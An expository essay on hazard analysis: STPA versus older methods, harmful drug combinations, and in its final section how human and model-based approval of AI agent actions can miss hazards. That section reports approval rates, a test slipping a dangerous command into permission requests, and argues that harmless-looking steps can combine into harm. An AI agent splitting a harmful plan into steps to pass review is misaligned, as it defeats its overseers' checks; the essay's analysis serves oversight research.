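Leveson and Thomas explain STPA using an aircraft's wheel brakes. The analysts begin by deciding which losses they want to prevent, including death or injury, damage to the aircraft and dissatisfied customers. One hazard that could lead to these losses is the aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas divide this into smaller hazards in how the aircraft slows down, speeds up and steers, such as not slowing down enough after landing, while taxiing or when the crew abandon a take-off.

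Analysts turn a hazard into a safety constraint by reversing it. Here, the aircraft must slow at a certain rate within a certain number of seconds of landing, and the designers fill in the numbers. The analysts deliberately leave brakes out of the hazard, because "brake failure" is only one cause and naming it might lead them to overlook the others.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control diagram. In a simplified version, the flight crew are at the top, a brake computer is in the middle and the wheel brakes are at the bottom. The crew can switch the computer on or off, arm its automatic braking, or bypass it and brake by hand. The analysts then work out what the computer needs to know to do its job, and which feedback could tell it:

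| The brake computer's job | What it has to know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Brake when the crew ask | Whether the crew are asking | Brake pedal |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | Whether the aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds and motion sensors |
| Brake automatically after a landing or an abandoned take-off | Whether the aircraft has landed or the crew have abandoned the take-off | Weight on the wheels and position of the throttle lever |

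The third step tests each command for ways it could be unsafe. STPA has four kinds of *unsafe control action*, and the analysts check every command against all of them. The command "brake", when it comes from the computer's automatic braking, produces these examples:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The computer does not brake after landing, although the crew armed it |
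| Giving the command | The computer brakes during a normal take-off |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | The computer starts to brake too many seconds after touchdown |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | The computer stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

The second row also covers braking that is too weak or uneven. The analysts turn each entry into a rule for the computer, such as "do not brake during a normal take-off". They list a dangerous command even when a safeguard should catch it. For example, the crew can brake by hand if the computer doesn't, but they may notice too late, and engineers would want the computer to brake properly anyway.

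Every entry includes a context, such as "after landing" or "during a normal take-off". Leveson and Thomas say that nobody can judge whether the command "brake" is unsafe without knowing the context. The same is true of a request to cancel a subscription.

The fourth step is to work out why a controller would give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one. Suppose the aircraft has landed with its automatic brakes armed and the computer does not brake. The computer's process model might still have the aircraft in the air. On a wet runway, the tyres can slide on a film of water, so the wheels may turn too slowly for the computer to register the landing. The aircraft could therefore fail to brake even though the brakes, sensors and computer are all working properly.

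Analysts call an explanation like this a *loss scenario*. A complete one gives a reason that somebody can act on, so "the computer received no touchdown signal" is incomplete. Leveson and Thomas give other reasons for the missing signal, including a delay in processing the wheel speeds, a landing in a crosswind and a broken sensor. They also consider cases where the computer sends the right command but the brakes do not respond, for instance because of a wiring error.

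Something similar happened to a Tupolev landing in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not register the landing. The automation's process model therefore still had the aircraft in the air, and the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed that they had deployed as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

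### How the older methods differ

*Fault tree analysis* starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or". *Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from each part, lists the ways it can fail, and works forwards to the effects on the system.

Engineers doing an FMEA of the brakes would ask what happens if the wheel-speed sensor breaks. The method would not naturally lead them to consider a working sensor measuring a wheel that is sliding on water. FMEA also examines only one cause at a time, according to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). It is therefore badly suited to finding dangers that need two things together, such as Spera's pair of capabilities.

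Fault trees are better at finding combinations. Analysts use them to find *minimal cut sets*, the smallest sets of events that cause the accident, which is the same idea as Spera's minimal unsafe sets. The notation allows an analyst to include an event such as "the wheels slide on water". Leveson and Thomas object that the method looks for chains of failures, and that to calculate a probability the analyst must treat those failures as random. They argue that software and people don't behave that way.

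Leveson and Thomas also describe a Navy pilot who, on orders, fired a dummy missile at the aircraft in front as a test. The aircraft's software was designed to choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. A list of ways the launcher could break would not include this accident, because the software worked as designed. An STPA analyst would have to ask when the command "fire" could be dangerous and what the pilot believed it would do.

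### Do people find more with STPA?

According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison with the older methods, STPA's users found all the scenarios that users of the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Results from other studies are more mixed.

The best controlled evidence comes from Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). They divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed automatic train doors, anti-lock car brakes and TCAS, the device from the Überlingen accident, to write safety requirements for the software. Each group used a different method on each system, rotated so that every system was analysed with every method. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis.

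| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The students who used STPA found more requirements and more types of requirement, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the differences were statistically significant. On average, the STPA users spent about 23% more time than the FMEA users and reported about 36% more requirements, so they reported slightly more per minute. They used almost all of the two hours and might have found more with more time. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

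These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of the existing items that a method finds. Nobody knew how many requirements there were to find, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's count by the number that all the groups reported. The three shares add up to 100%, which suggests that they counted a requirement twice if two methods produced it. Each group also merged its findings into one list, so the comparison rests on nine lists, three for each method. The count also doesn't show which requirements would have prevented an accident.

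Sulaman and colleagues got a different result. They applied FMEA to a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react, then compared the results with an STPA of the same system that one of them had done earlier. The FMEA found 21 hazards and the STPA found 22. Of these, 13 were found by both methods, eight only by the FMEA and nine only by the STPA. They concluded that the methods gave similar results.

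This contradicts the claim that STPA users always find everything the older methods do. However, Sulaman and colleagues used a version of FMEA that, unlike the traditional kind, also covers software defects and errors at interfaces. The totals are hard to compare too, because some STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each.

A supporter of STPA could also question how they applied it. Many of their STPA "hazards" describe a component that fails or sends a wrong signal, while Leveson and Thomas insist that a hazard must be a state of the whole system. Leveson (2026) complains more generally that comparisons of STPA with HAZOP often pit HAZOP experts against STPA beginners, and often use very simple systems. HAZOP is a method common in the chemical industry, in which a team asks how flows, pressures and other quantities could depart from the design. Her complaint is fair,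 but it also means that some of STPA's advantage depends on who uses it.

Leveson considers a study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and colleagues (2022) the best comparison with HAZOP. An experienced HAZOP team analysed the plant's system for removing carbon dioxide before it went into service and recommended 436 actions. The team missed the need to close a gas supply valve when one of the plant's units shut down, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. Later, a team of STPA experts analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information available before the plant started. They identified the causes of the fire and the corrections it required, with less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time.

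This is strong evidence that people using STPA can find a real danger that experts using HAZOP missed, but it can't show how often that happens. The researchers used a plant where the HAZOP team had already missed something important, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA on this test. Where a HAZOP team finds every serious danger, there may be no accident to study. A fairer test would have new teams use both methods on a set of systems, including some where the original analysis worked.

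Google has tried STPA on the reliability of its online services, where the loss is a service that stops working. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites Google's account of the pilot by Falzone and Thomas (2021). Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small amount of work, although somebody had to judge afterwards which incidents the analysis would have prevented. Mylius mentions no team that used another method on the same services, so the pilot is evidence that STPA is useful, but not that it works better than other methods.

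Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The system was an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. He drew the control diagram, listed the unsafe control actions and worked out possible causes for a few of them. His main finding was that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He does not claim that only STPA could have found them, and the safety case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. He recommends that AI companies add STPA to their existing safety work.

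Many of the people who test STPA also have a stake in it. Leveson's reference for the fertiliser study appears to list John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with her. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner piloted their experiment on three people from their own research group, one of whom was developing software for STPA. They describe an earlier study in which Leveson and others compared STPA with aviation's standard process, using the wheel-brake example, and found that the standard process missed hazards. None of this makes the results wrong, and keeping the STPA team ignorant of the fire was a good precaution. But Leveson herself says there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and the published ones have weaknesses.

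### Different analysts, different answers

STPA gives analysts a set of questions, which they answer using their own judgement. They decide which losses matter, where the system ends and which commands go on the diagram. Two careful teams could draw different diagrams and so produce different lists.

Leveson and Thomas reply that the procedure makes up for some mistakes. If an analyst mislabels a command as feedback, the check for unsafe commands will skip it, but the later search for missing or delayed feedback should reveal the same danger. Analysts also record which hazard each unsafe command could cause, so a reviewer can follow and challenge the reasoning.

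That does not help with anything the analysts left off the diagram. Leveson and Thomas say that control diagrams usually omit how close together parts are and how a fire could spread between them. For dangers of that kind, such as Concorde's burst tyre, someone has to look at the physical layout.

### An analysis without probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a loss is. In *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, Kaloudi and Li compared four methods on a hypothetical swarm of drones. They judged that a version of STPA extended to cover security could represent interactions and feedback loops but could not handle uncertainty. Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from a diagram of causes, could handle uncertainty, but Kaloudi and Li thought they could not identify the likelihood of dependencies between components.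 The methods were compared only on paper, so the study doesn't show which would find more hazards.

People need probabilities to decide what to fix first. An airline that can afford only one change to its brakes would want to know whether wet runways or wiring errors are more likely to send an aircraft off the end of the runway. STPA lets analysts rank scenarios by the losses they could lead to, but these two can lead to the same loss, so that ranking would not show which to fix first.

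In STAMP, Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, not by how likely parts are to fail. She and Thomas also distrust the probabilities that other methods produce. They cite a manufacturer's estimate that cells in its aircraft batteries would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system to remove smoke, but the battery malfunction shut down the power unit that the system depended on.

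This is a good reason to distrust estimates that assume parts fail independently, but not to ignore a well-measured frequency, such as how often runways are wet at a given airport. Analysts could use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate probabilities for those they have data on.

### Cost, and handing the work to language models

The evidence on time and cost is mixed. Beginners in Stuttgart took longer with STPA, while the experts using it at the fertiliser plant took less than half as long as the HAZOP team. Leveson says that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper, particularly once people have experience with it, but that her field still needs cost comparisons with HAZOP.

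Every command needs at least four checks, so a system with 50 commands needs at least 200 before anyone looks for causes. Each check can identify several unsafe control actions, each with several possible loss scenarios. Mylius thinks language models could do part of this work because STPA divides it into small, clearly defined tasks whose results people can trace and check. He also notes research that treats the use of language models for safety arguments as experimental.

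Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool of this kind in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* A language model reads a description of a system and proposes losses, hazards and controllers. The software then creates four slots for each command, one for each kind of unsafe control action. The model has to fill every slot with either an example or a reason why that kind doesn't apply.

Tetteh and colleagues point out that such a tool can itself be dangerous. It may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". So they applied STPA to the tool and derived 29 principles for how it should behave. They then counted how many of these appeared when language models used the tool to analyse its own design. A pair of strong models produced 26 and a weaker pair produced 15. The models' instructions already contained the principles,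 which may have helped. In another test, though, analyses made without any such instructions mentioned the most hazards specific to AI tools.

These results suggest that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of human analyst. They don't show that either pair would have prevented an accident, because the researchers' software counted a principle as present when the text contained certain wording. Analyses are also hard to compare. An early version of the tool reported that the models disagreed completely because they had given the same controllers different names. Tetteh and colleagues report that one of their early findings disappeared when they repeated the test under stricter conditions.

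### Can an analysis be complete?

Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe control action are "provably complete", meaning that no fifth kind exists. This is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in how long it lasts. But analysts can still miss cases, because they have to think of the commands, the contexts in which each is dangerous, and the reasons a controller might get it wrong. The handbook's list of reasons for a missing touchdown signal, for example, is open-ended and finishes with "Etc."

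Tetteh and colleagues' software has the same limit. It guarantees that the model considers every kind of danger for every command on a list, but the model writes that list. Nobody can check that the list is complete, because the purpose of the analysis is to find the commands and conditions that matter. The number of contexts also grows quickly as conditions are added. If ten yes-or-no conditions could affect whether a command is safe, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and analysts will examine only those that seem important.

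Analysts have process models too, and these can also be wrong. At Moerdijk, according to Leveson, the hazard analysts also believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene. STPA would have led them to ask what might happen if the operators added heat at the wrong time, but their answer would have relied on the same mistaken belief. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind an analysis and watching for changes that could make them false. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion. If someone at Moerdijk had been responsible for checking the assumption that the catalyst was inert to ethylbenzene, the new catalyst would have been a reason to repeat the tests.

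## Why do drugs approved one by one cause harm together?

A company that develops a drug doesn't know which other drugs its patients will take, whereas engineers who analyse an aircraft's brakes know which other parts the aircraft will have. The company tests its own drug and a regulator approves it. Patients later combine it with other drugs at home, sometimes on the advice of several doctors who have never spoken to each other.

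Drugs can interact in two ways, even when none is faulty and every dose is correct. In a *pharmacokinetic* interaction, one drug changes how much of another is in the body. In a *pharmacodynamic* interaction, drugs act on the same organ without changing each other's levels, and their effects combine. For example, two medicines that each make people slightly drowsy can together make them too drowsy to drive.

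### When one drug raises the level of another

The liver and gut contain enzymes, proteins that break drugs down so that the body can get rid of them. Many belong to a family called cytochrome P450, such as CYP3A4. If one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down another, the second drug builds up, and a patient who takes the normal dose can have the effects of an overdose.

Pharmacologists measure a patient's *exposure* to a drug by the area under the curve of its concentration in the blood over time, which reflects both how high the level gets and how long it stays there. *A Review of CYP-Mediated Drug Interactions* gives a formula, which it credits to Rowland and Matin, for how much a blocker increases exposure:

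exposure ratio = 1 / (f/(1 + I/K) + 1 − f)

The exposure ratio is the exposure with the blocker divided by the exposure without it. Here f is the fraction of the drug that the body normally clears through the enzyme, and I is the concentration of the blocker. K, the inhibition constant, is the concentration at which the blocker halves the enzyme's normal rate, so a low K means a potent blocker.

The formula works because exposure to a drug doubles when the body clears it half as fast. If the normal rate of clearance is 1, the enzyme contributes f, and the blocker divides that contribution by 1 + I/K. The body's other routes still contribute 1 − f. Adding this to the reduced contribution from the enzyme gives the new rate of clearance, and 1 divided by that rate is the exposure ratio.

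Suppose the enzyme clears 90% of a drug, so f = 0.9, and the blocker's concentration is ten times K. The enzyme's contribution falls from 0.9 to 0.9/11, or about 0.08. The other routes still contribute 0.1, so total clearance is about 0.18 of normal. Exposure is therefore 1/0.18, or about 5.5, times normal, and a patient who takes one tablet gets as much exposure as from five and a half.

The result depends heavily on f:

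| Share cleared by the enzyme (f) | Exposure ratio when I/K = 10 | Exposure ratio when the enzyme stops completely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 |

A drug that depends almost entirely on one enzyme is vulnerable, but the dependence does no harm until the patient takes a blocker of that enzyme. A strong blocker may also be harmless by itself. Predicting the danger requires knowing f for one drug, I/K for the other, and whether the extra exposure would hurt the patient.

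Some drugs have the opposite effect. They make the body produce more of an enzyme, which breaks down another drug so quickly that it may stop working.

### Three drugs that came off the market

*Beyond Body Weight* explains that the allergy drug terfenadine blocks a channel that heart cells use to reset between beats. Patients who took it alone were normally safe, because the enzyme CYP3A4 turned nearly all of it into fexofenadine before it could reach the heart. But ketoconazole (an antifungal), erythromycin (an antibiotic) and grapefruit juice block CYP3A4. When patients took terfenadine with one of these, the terfenadine built up, and some patients developed dangerous heart rhythms or died suddenly.

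As reports of this grew, the FDA, the American drug regulator, asked the manufacturer to withdraw terfenadine, and it left the market in 1998. According to *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect*, the FDA acted partly because it had approved a safer alternative. The alternative was fexofenadine, the substance that the body makes from terfenadine. Switching to it resembles the intrinsically safe designs that Leveson and Thomas prefer, because the switch removed the hazard instead of relying on an enzyme to guard against it.

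Mibefradil, which Hoffmann-La Roche began selling in 1997 for high blood pressure and chest pain, was dangerous because it blocked CYP3A4 and CYP2D6, enzymes that break down many other drugs. *Chemical Aspects of Human and Environmental Overload with Fluorine* says that common antibiotics, antihistamines and cancer drugs could therefore rise to dangerous levels in patients who took it. Roche withdrew it in 1998 after continued reports of harm, some of it fatal.

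Cerivastatin, which lowers cholesterol, is a less clear example. It left the world market in 2001 because some patients died of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments* reports that 12 of the 31 people whose deaths had been reported were also taking gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. But that leaves 19 deaths, and reported death rates were 16 to 86 times higher than for similar drugs, so cerivastatin was probably more dangerous than its competitors even without gemfibrozil.

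The body has two main ways of breaking down cerivastatin, which *Dietary Modulation of CYP3A4 and Its Impact on Statins and Antidiabetic Drugs* describes as some protection against enzyme blockers. But the enzyme CYP2C8 takes part in both, and gemfibrozil blocks CYP2C8. Gemfibrozil alone could therefore weaken both defences, just as one cause could weaken both of Challenger's seals.

Within three or four months of launching cerivastatin in the United States in 1998, Bayer had internal documents showing several cases of harm from its combination with gemfibrozil. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a review by Psaty and colleagues of the company's documents, which came out during lawsuits.

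### A painkiller added to two blood-pressure drugs

The best-known example of effects that combine is the mix of three common types of medicine that doctors call the "triple whammy". Blood enters each of the kidney's filters through one vessel and leaves through another, and the pressure in between pushes fluid through the filter. *Diuretics* make the body shed water, which reduces the volume of blood. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen narrow the vessel leading in. *ACE inhibitors* and *angiotensin receptor blockers*, two closely related kinds of blood-pressure drug, widen the vessel leading out. Each of these changes tends to lower the pressure in the filter.

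Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers*, looked for the effect in British medical records. They followed 487,372 people on blood-pressure drugs for an average of 5.9 years, during which 2,215 were admitted to hospital with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They compared each of these patients with up to ten others of the same age and sex who had been in the study equally long.

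Adding a painkiller to one of the blood-pressure drugs did not raise the rate of kidney injury overall, but adding it to a diuretic and one of the other two raised the rate by 31% (rate ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.53). The rate was 82% higher in the first 30 days of taking all three, and there was no detectable difference after 90 days.

Lapi and colleagues' explanation is that the kidney can make up for two of the drugs but not for all three. If a patient takes a diuretic and a painkiller, less blood reaches the filter, but the body narrows the vessel leading out and keeps the pressure up. If the patient takes an ACE inhibitor and a painkiller, the body can't narrow that vessel, but the volume of blood is normal, so enough still reaches the filter. With all three, less blood reaches the filter and the vessel leading out can't narrow. This looks like a real case of Spera's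 rule with three conditions, in which no pair is dangerous.

The study doesn't quite establish that, though. Each comparison measured what happened when a painkiller was added to drugs the patient already took, so Lapi and colleagues tested only two of the three possible pairs. They used the third, a diuretic with an ACE inhibitor or angiotensin receptor blocker, as the baseline for the triple and did not compare it with either drug alone. They also found a hint of early danger in the first 30 days of combining a diuretic with a painkiller, when the rate ratio was 1.46, although the interval (0.96 to 2.24) included no effect.

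Later research in Japan confirms that the painkiller adds to the risk of kidney injury but disagrees with earlier findings about the three-drug combination. Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025), in *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, studied 41,904 people who started a painkiller while taking a diuretic and an ACE-inhibitor-type drug. Their rate of kidney injury was 20.0 per 1,000 person-years, about twice the 9.6 among people who took only the two blood-pressure drugs.

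Both rates are far above the 7 per 10,000 in the British study. The Japanese patients had a median age of 78 and more than half had heart failure, while Lapi and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of kidney disease. A 31% increase on the British average would mean about two extra cases a year for every 10,000 people, and the Japanese figures imply about 100 for every 10,000.

In *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026) studied 92,880 people who had suffered a kidney injury, comparing periods when each person took the drugs with periods when the same person did not. This removes the effect of differences between people that stay constant, such as sex or a long-standing illness. The risk was almost the same when people took all three drugs as when they took only a diuretic and a painkiller (a ratio of 1.01).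 This suggests that the pair is the dangerous combination and that the third drug adds little risk.

Some of the study's other results are also reasons for caution. The rate of kidney injury was nearly ten times as high in periods on a diuretic alone as in periods on none of the drugs. Doctors often prescribe diuretics when a patient's heart or kidneys get worse, so the illness probably explains part of that difference. When the researchers counted only each person's first kidney injury, the triple appeared safer than the pair, with less than half the rate. It would be strange if another drug that lowers the pressure in the filter protected it that well. Perhaps the triple looked safer because doctors stop ACE inhibitors in the patients whose kidneys worry them most.

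There is good evidence that adding a painkiller to these two blood-pressure drugs is risky, but researchers still disagree about whether the danger requires all three drugs. Many people are exposed to it. In the 2025 study's database, 365,649 people took both blood-pressure drugs within a single year, and 102,457 of them (28%) also took an anti-inflammatory painkiller.

### Nobody can test every combination

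If there are n drugs, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three. For 2,000 drugs that makes

2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs

2,000 × 1,999 × 1,998 / 6 = 1,331,334,000 triples

At a thousand tests a year, testing every pair of drugs would take about 2,000 years, and testing every triple would take more than a million years. These figures don't account for doses, the order in which a patient starts the drugs, or differences between patients.

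A single patient takes far fewer drugs. Someone on five drugs has ten pairs and ten triples, and someone on ten drugs has 45 pairs and 120 triples. A doctor or pharmacist who has the whole list can check the pairs for known interactions. Taking many drugs at once, often five or more, is called *polypharmacy*, and it is most common among older people. *Hospitalisations Related to the Combination of ACE Inhibitors and/or Angiotensin Receptor Blockers*, an Italian study, found 80 emergency patients with harm linked to the triple whammy. Their median age was 85, and doctors suspected a total of 261 drugs, an average of more than three per patient.

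Even one combination can be hard to test. Lapi and colleagues needed about three million person-years of records to detect a 31% increase in a rare injury. A clinical trial before approval, with perhaps a few thousand volunteers, would almost certainly have missed it.

### A short list of enzymes and transporters

Regulators avoid most of this work by testing each drug against certain proteins in the body instead of against other drugs. ICH's guideline *Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), also known as M12, sets out how. ICH is an international council that brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry to agree on common rules. The guideline focuses on seven cytochrome P450 enzymes (counting CYP3A4 and its close relative CYP3A5 as one) and nine *transporters*, proteins that carry substances into and out of cells.

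For each protein on the list, a company can ask whether it handles the new drug, whether the drug blocks it, and whether the drug makes the body produce more of it. For 2,000 drugs and 16 proteins, that makes at most 96,000 questions, compared with nearly two million pairs of drugs. Laboratory tests on cells or liver extracts can answer most of these questions.

The formula for exposure explains why this works. *Quantitative prediction of intravenous drug interactions caused by cytochromes P450 inhibitors* uses a version that needs only one number for each drug, either the share of the drug that an enzyme clears or, if the drug blocks that enzyme, how strongly it does so. If 100 drugs depend on an enzyme and 50 others block it, there are 5,000 pairs, but researchers need only 150 numbers to estimate the size of every interaction.

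The guideline's cut-offs also make more sense with the formula in hand. If an enzyme accounts for at least 25% of a drug's elimination, the company generally has to study the interaction in people. At 25%, even a complete block raises exposure by only a third, so interactions through less important enzymes will usually be small. In the other direction, a company can normally rule out a drug as a blocker if its highest free concentration in the blood is less than one fiftieth of K. With I/K at 0.02, a drug that depends entirely on the enzyme would rise by only 2%. (The real margin is smaller, because concentrations in the liver can be higher than in the blood.)

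If the laboratory tests do not rule out a problem, the company can use a computer model or give volunteers the new drug together with a well-understood one. ICH calls a blocker "strong" if it raises exposure to a sensitive drug at least fivefold, "moderate" if at least twofold and "weak" if at least 1.25-fold. If a strong blocker of CYP3A doesn't change exposure to a new drug, the company can generally assume that weaker ones won't either and skip testing them.

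This approach would have identified mibefradil as a blocker of two enzymes on the list. It would also have shown that terfenadine builds up when a patient takes ketoconazole. But nobody could have recognised that as dangerous without knowing what terfenadine does to the heart, and *Beyond Body Weight* notes that drug companies did not routinely test for this effect at the time.

The guideline deals mainly with pairs, although ICH recognises that patients may take more than two interacting drugs. It lists blocking more than one of the enzymes that clear a drug as a complex case. Suppose one enzyme clears 45% of a drug, another clears 45%, and other routes clear the remaining 10%. A medicine that completely blocks either enzyme leaves 55% of normal clearance, so exposure rises to 1.8 times normal. Taking both blockers leaves only 10%, so exposure rises to ten times normal. Multiplying the two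 separate increases would give only about 3.3 times. In this example, nobody needs to test all three drugs together to foresee the danger, because it can be calculated from the share each enzyme clears.

### What the list leaves out

ICH states that "clinical evaluation of all possible combinations of drugs is not feasible". Its guideline covers only drugs that change each other's levels, mainly through enzymes and transporters, and excludes pharmacodynamic interactions. So a diuretic, an ACE inhibitor and a painkiller could pass every test in the guideline and still injure a kidney together, because the harm doesn't depend on any of them changing the level of another. The guideline also excludes interactions with food, such as the one between terfenadine and grapefruit juice, and leaves them to regional guidelines.

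When a company finds an interaction, the drug's label can include instructions for doctors to avoid the combination, lower a dose, give the drugs at different times, monitor the patient or choose a substitute. These measures depend on somebody knowing that the patient takes both drugs. One doctor may not know what another has prescribed, and a patient who buys ibuprofen without a prescription may not think to mention it.

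Regulators also collect reports of harm after approval, which is how the dangers of terfenadine and mibefradil became clear. But someone has to suspect the drugs before reporting them. The sudden deaths and muscle breakdown caused by the withdrawn drugs were unusual enough to attract attention, while kidney injury in an 85-year-old has many possible causes. The Italian study's 80 patients accumulated from 2007 to 2018, and only nine had kidney problems. We can't tell from those numbers how often the combination causes harm, because nobody counted the patients whose doctors did not suspect the drugs.

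### Predicting large combinations from pairs

Patients with tuberculosis or cancer often need several drugs at once, and researchers who design these treatments also face more possible combinations than they can test. *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions* (Katzir, Cokol and colleagues, 2019) offers a partial solution, a model that uses measurements of pairs at a few doses to predict accurately what three or four drugs do at any dose. The paper then extends the approach to larger combinations. For ten drugs, this would mean measuring 45 pairs instead of all 1,013 combinations of two or more.

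In *Prediction of drug cocktail effects when the number of measurements is limited*, Zimmer, Tendler and colleagues (2017) tested whether measuring a single dose of each drug is enough to predict the effects of combinations. They measured every combination of six chemotherapy drugs on two kinds of cancer cell to compare the predictions with real results. *Design principles to assemble drug combinations for effective tuberculosis therapy* reports that laboratory measurements of drug pairs could partly distinguish which treatments of three to five drugs had beaten the standard treatment in animals.

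One formula of this kind appears in *Minimal biophysical model of combined antibiotic action*. Let y be how fast bacteria grow with a drug, as a fraction of their normal rate. For drugs A, B and C,

y(ABC) = y(A)·y(BC) + y(B)·y(AC) + y(C)·y(AB) − 2·y(A)·y(B)·y(C)

Suppose each drug alone cuts growth to 0.8. If each pair cuts it to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), the drugs are acting independently, and the formula predicts 0.512 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) for all three. If each pair instead cuts growth to 0.5, the drugs strengthen one another, and the formula predicts about 0.18.

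Suppose that no single drug and no pair has any effect, so every y on the right-hand side is 1. The formula gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, meaning that the three together have no effect either. It must give this answer because it has no term for an effect that occurs only when all three drugs are present. If Lapi and colleagues are right about the kidney, this kind of prediction would miss the danger.

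It is hard to say how often such effects occur. *Multiobjective optimization identifies cancer-selective combination therapies* notes that no large data set covers most combinations of three or more drugs, and calls predictions from pairs "necessarily an approximation". The successful predictions also concern how well drugs kill bacteria or cancer cells, which researchers can measure directly in every pair. But to predict a rare side effect such as kidney injury from pairs, researchers would first need reliable rates for each pair, and they still disagree about diuretics taken with painkillers after studies of hundreds of thousands of patients.

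## What does approving an AI plan step by step miss?

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time is better placed than a drug company to foresee interactions, because the earlier actions are on record and the agent often has a plan for the rest. This helps only to the extent that the reviewer sees and uses that information.

### Permission prompts

Most of the figures come from agents that write and run software. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. OpenAI's Codex lets its agent work without asking inside a *sandbox* and requests permission only for actions outside it. Users can allow such an action once or allow that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

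Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97%. Most requests are for routine commands and deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing manual approval.

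*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants in another experiment did better but still approved between 40% and 67% of the requests for actions that went too far, depending on how the experiment handled permissions.

Many users don't review the steps at all. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of their sessions, and that share rises above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry.

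People who do review approval requests often have little information to judge them by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in real products show one raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a routine-looking request to run a script called setup.py permits whatever code the script contains.

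Software now does much of this reviewing. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user chose otherwise. In this mode, a second model checks risky actions before they run. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox in a sample of internal traffic. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check them, and it refuses 7 of the other 720.

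The command in Anthropic's experiment was dangerous by itself, so a tester who read it carefully could have refused it. Careful reading helps less when two requests are each harmless but dangerous together.

### The argument for distrusting step approval

The argument goes like this:

1. A plan can produce a hazard through the combined effect of several steps.
2. Someone who reviews a step judges that step's own effect.
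3. A step can therefore pass review and still help to produce a hazard.
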